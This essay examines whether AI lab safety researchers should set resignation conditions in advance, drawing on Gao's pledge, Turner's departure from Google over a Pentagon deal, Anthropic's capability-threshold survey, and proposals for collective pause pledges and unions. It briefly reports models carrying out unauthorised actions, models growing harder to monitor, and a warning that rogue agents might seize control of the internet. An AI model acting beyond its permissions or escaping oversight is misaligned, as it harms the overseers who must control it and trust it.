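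Another objection was that slowing OpenAI down might just let Google DeepMind or xAI take the lead, and that doing alignment research badly would be one of the worst things an employee could do. An employee who deliberately does poor work also has to keep it secret, so they cannot warn the public as they could by resigning openly.

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge about how to behave in the job. Safety staff at the labs would promise not to work on capabilities, and to take on a project, even one the company called safety work, only if they had judged it good on balance. They would acknowledge that other work might bring promotion or respect more easily, and commit to resisting that incentive. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respected, and to expose their own ideas to criticism.

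The pledge would rule out much of what the labs call safety work. Gao said it would have barred them from directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It would also have barred work on the documents that set out how a model should behave, which is close to the job Carlsmith took at Anthropic.

One commenter thought safety staff should just quit, because reinforcement learning from human feedback had begun as safety work and ended up speeding up the race. Another made the familiar argument about who would replace them. A third worried that people who took the pledge would have another reason to convince themselves their projects were good. Someone also suggested that employees could instead donate to safety causes to make up for the harm their work did, but Gao thought some harms could not be priced that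 way. A critic of the donation idea noted that people who donate to causes they believe in still have a motive to keep earning. The critic thought employees could resist pressure more easily if they gave everything they earned above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity.

Gao's pledge would apply every time an employee chose a project, while a resignation condition may never be met. But the pledge doesn't specify when to leave, so someone could keep it for years while the company got worse. Gao had never formally pledged anything, but reported following roughly these rules throughout five years at OpenAI.

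## Do conditions stated in advance do any good?

The case for stating resignation conditions in advance has four premises:

1. Pay, friendships and habit gradually change what an employee finds acceptable.
2. People compare each change at their company with the one before it, and not with what they would have accepted when they joined.
3. A written condition keeps the original standard in view.
4. If the condition is public, other people can notice when the company crosses it, even if the employee doesn't.

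If all four hold, an employee who publishes conditions is more likely to leave at the point where they once thought they should.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes the strongest version of the first claim. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told safety-minded staff that the company would influence them, not the other way round, and that they had been "frogboiled", meaning that they had failed to notice a gradual change. In 2016 Elmore thought it was worth placing safety people at OpenAI because AI companies were small enough for newcomers to shape. Elmore thinks this stopped being true around the release of ChatGPT, but people went on believing the companies were on their side. If Elmore is right, the original reason for joining had disappeared, and a written condition might have helped staff notice.

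A commenter called Jason took no position on whether anyone should work at the labs, but thought two of Elmore's assumptions deserved attention, namely that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige affect their beliefs and that they overestimate their influence on others. Within any group, the total influence people have on each other equals the total they receive from each other, so employees who all believe they are changing their colleagues more than their colleagues change them cannot all be right.

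Jason suggested setting yellow lines for reconsidering and red lines for leaving. He also wanted employees to plan how they would check, as objectively as possible, whether the company was influencing them, though he accepted that there might be no good way to do it. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people at the labs, and that the pressure to keep quiet seemed worse among people who wanted jobs in AI policy, but he, like everyone else in the thread, had only impressions to go on.

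Lovely recounts a suggestive case in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2017 the founders of DeepMind tried to break away from Google because they were worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed. They may have had other reasons to stay, but they also stopped pressing for what they had wanted.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a researcher joins a company believing that its work has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and at the time would quit if the risk reached 5 percent. Over the next three years the company makes six changes, such as shortening a safety test or releasing a model sooner than planned, and each adds one percentage point. Each time, the researcher decides that one more point isn't worth quitting over. The risk is now 8 percent, and the researcher has never decided that 8 percent is acceptable.

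If they had written down a yellow line at 4 percent and a red line at 5, they would have reconsidered after the second change and left after the third.

A written risk threshold only helps if the researcher's estimates stay honest. Someone whose judgement has drifted may look at a real risk of 8 percent and call it 4. A condition tied to an event, such as the company dropping a particular test, is harder to misjudge. The researcher may also have learned something since joining. If they now believe that a less careful rival would take the company's place and create a 15 percent risk, they may be right to stay. The researcher can't tell from the written condition whether they have learned something or their judgement has drifted, but they do have to explain what has changed.

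Google's experience shows that a company without a line set in advance can decide each case as it comes up and never violate its principles. In 2018 Google published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed and had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Alexander Turner, a research scientist there, objected that a principle is a commitment people make beforehand so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

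Turner also tried to hold colleagues to a public promise. In 2018 Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, Hassabis and more than 5,000 other people pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract says the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considered this wording non-binding. He argued that colleagues who had signed the pledge should explain how staying was consistent with it, say they no longer stood by it, or quit.

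Hassabis and Dean stayed. Publishing the pledge let somebody notice a possible breach, as the fourth premise predicts, but it didn't make the signers leave. They could also reply that they had never promised to resign, since Turner inferred that commitment from the words "nor support".

### Vague conditions

Whoever writes a condition also has to interpret it, and when the time comes they may have reasons to interpret it generously. People have argued, for example, over whether version 3 of the RSP crossed Hatfield-Dodds's line. Anthropic also had to interpret a condition of its own when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Stricter rules would have come into force if the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether it could. Eleven thought this unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

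Anthropic then went back to the five who had said yes, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that. All five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the company reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it. A LessWrong user pointed out that Anthropic had not questioned the other eleven in the same way. The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, but it could only reduce the number of yes answers. An employee reviewing their own red line, alone and with a salary at stake, could easily be just as selective.

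More precise wording helps up to a point. One forum user proposed defining red lines by what developers do, such as how much computing power they use or which safety tests they run, rather than by what a model can do or whether a disaster has happened. It is easier for an employee to find out whether the company ran a test than whether a model has become dangerous. But management also knows exactly what to avoid when a line is precise. A LessWrong post on unions predicted that a company facing such lines would look for every loophole that let it carry on without technically crossing them.

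Vagueness is less of a problem in yellow lines than in red ones, because an employee who applies a yellow line too early spends some time and thought but keeps their job. A person could have several vague yellow lines and only one or two precise red ones.

Bad lines may still do damage. Another LessWrong user argued that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful, and compared the AI industry to officials who keep moving a "do not drink below this line" sign as a reservoir empties. The user who favoured defining lines by developers' actions replied that ignoring or moving a line is a signal. But I doubt an employer would take much notice of an employee who has already let one deadline for quitting pass.

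### What a lone departure achieves

Someone who sets conditions years ahead may pick the wrong ones, because circumstances change. Hassabis came to this view after failing to get Google to accept a semi-independent structure for DeepMind. He told a biographer that with fixed principles "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", and that it was better to earn Google's trust and have a say when a safety question came up. Turner answered that an insider with a say faces the same pressures as a governance board, and also has shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. He added that Hassabis's influence had not produced any binding limits in the Pentagon contract.

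An employee can also revise a condition that turns out to be wrong. If they do it openly, and before the company is about to trigger it, other people can judge whether the reasons are good.

The other worry is that the staff who remain will be less cautious. In a LessWrong discussion of Leo Gao's pledge, one commenter argued that when a single worried employee quits, little changes except that the lab becomes slightly less aware of risk. The commenter guessed that if only some of the worried staff left, AI progress would slow by 1 percent and the field's awareness of the danger would fall by 10 percent. The newsletter writer Alberto similarly expects the remaining staff to go faster once the people holding them back have left.

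A second commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves can put the same effort into opposing the company from outside, and believed Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. Elmore doubted that replacements would make much difference either way, since safety staff had so little influence. When a reader asked why the companies paid safety staff so well, another suggested that the staff might be helping to make money without making anything safer.

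These arguments are about when to leave, and they don't show that deciding beforehand is a mistake. Someone who stays to have influence could decide in advance to resign if they lose it, for example if management overrules their safety objections to three releases in a row.

Resigning, however, uses up an employee's bargaining power. One LessWrong commenter called it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy". Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace, or Dean alone. Most employees don't have that leverage. Lovely adds that even leading researchers will lose theirs if AI systems learn to do their work, so if a condition for resigning is met late, the company may no longer need them.

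### The price of keeping the promise

Nothing forces an employee to act on a condition, and doing so can be expensive. According to the unions post, nobody would give up millions of dollars in unvested equity over one worrying test result. Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, people on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

It is easy to say what you would do, and saying it can sometimes benefit you. One applicant told Axios that in Anthropic's culture interview, they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A candidate who wants the job can guess the right answer. Another applicant wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it.

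Employees can make their promises more believable by making them easier to keep, for example by living well below a lab salary, as Jason suggested. Nonprofits, which are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, could also offer jobs to foreign staff who resign. But they would need real work for these people and might have to hire dozens at once.

### Three resignations

Some people do give up money to leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. Staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity shortly before a planned stock market listing that could have valued the company at close to $2 trillion. However, he told Axios that he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

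Coxon had published no conditions. According to Alberto, he had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI before. Even a strict condition about Anthropic's conduct might not have made him leave, because he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left because models were becoming harder to monitor and he expected that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting.

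In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views for Coxon's resignation within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also wrote a blog post warning that large numbers of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported the post as a call to slow down, but paddo described it as a plan to keep building.

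It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Nolan reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken steps, partly in response to the July letter on pacing AI development, to pause training after their models carried out unauthorised actions. Coxon's departure probably made the subject harder to avoid, but there is no sign that it stopped either company from developing stronger models.

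Turner's case is different because he did most of his work before he left. He organised a petition asking Dean to oppose an unrestricted Pentagon deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. He persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the government. Press reports said Google staff's signatures on the brief made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on the company. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis passed them to policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

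Google signed anyway, and Turner found he could not keep working there. In his account of these months, he mentions no resignation condition that he had published. He began thinking about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and believed he would have stayed a few more months if it hadn't. The deal was in effect his red line, but management did not have to weigh his departure as a stated consequence of signing. He left without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. The contract did not change, and he knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal.

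Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher whose last day at Anthropic was February 9, 2026, cited neither a condition for resigning nor an event that triggered his departure. In his resignation letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there and had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. Confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing internal documents in which he had set out his concerns in more detail.

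The letter spread widely, and podcasts and news programmes invited him on, but he chose a period of silence. He left 15 days before version 3 of the RSP took effect, and readers cannot tell from the letter whether any particular decision made him leave. They would have learned more from his departure if he had already published a condition for resigning.

None of the three resignations is evidence that published conditions work. They show that people can leave without having published one, and that a departure can attract attention without changing the decision that prompted it. Of the cases here, the weapons pledge comes closest to testing a public commitment, and its best-known signers at Google stayed.

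### Stopping together

A conditional pledge is meant to solve the problem of acting alone. In the version *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026, each person promises to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety projects. A website would verify where signers worked and publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies. It would keep signers' names secret unless the pledge took effect. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed.

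Suppose N is 50 and K is three (again, the numbers are invented), so the pledge takes effect only once 50 people have signed at each of three companies. If 120 people sign at the first company, 80 at the second and 49 at the third, none of the 249 signers has to do anything. If one more person signs at the third company, all 250 stop work for three months.

This largely answers the objection about lone departures, because nobody stops alone, rival companies lose staff at the same time, and the careful people can return afterwards. The trigger is also clear, since it is a count. It is less clear what the signers have to stop doing, because safety research can also make models more capable.

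The pledge reduces but doesn't eliminate what people could lose by acting. They would lose much less by going three months without pay than by resigning, but a company could fire them for walking out, and they would then lose their unvested shares and perhaps their visas. Nothing forces them to keep their word, either. Turner had avoided relying on a large coalition at Google for this reason. Management could offer a few senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and once some accepted, the rest would doubt one another. The pledge also depends on how many people sign, not how many actually stop work, so if 30 of the 50 at the third company went back to work, the other signers would still be bound to stay out.

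Requiring enough signatures everywhere gives the least worried workforce a veto. In the example, one missing signature at the third company holds back 249 people. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that dropping that company would weaken the pause. They estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from xAI staff.

The pledge does little about normalization, because its trigger does not depend on what a company does. If everyone at a lab has grown used to rising risk, the count will stay low. The published totals might help a little by letting a worried employee see how many colleagues feel the same. The proposer could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

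The unions post suggested that employees all sign the same agreement to resign if the company did certain things. A third party would keep their names confidential and tell the employer how many had signed. A company that called itself safety-focused but had no signers would look bad. Someone would still have to decide when the company had done one of the things in the agreement, and the writer conceded that giving this job to the third party might only move the problem.

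A union could do more to reduce what lab staff risk by acting on their principles. One commenter noted that union contracts already include protection against unfair dismissal, help with immigration, and shares that continue to vest during a strike. But in the United States, employers have to bargain with unions only over pay, hours and working conditions, not business strategy. Supervisors can't join, and companies can permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions. An earlier forum post, *Unions for AI safety?*, raised the question of whether such well-paid people would see themselves as workers who needed a union, though it noted that they could fund one generously.

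Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise in May 2026. According to Lovely, they wanted an independent ethics body, a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google said no, they were considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back important improvements to products such as Gemini while doing enough minor work to avoid detection. Those strikes would be open to the same charge of dishonesty as the proposal that OpenAI's staff should quietly work badly. A right to refuse would avoid that charge and let employees act on a red line without having to resign and give up their shares.
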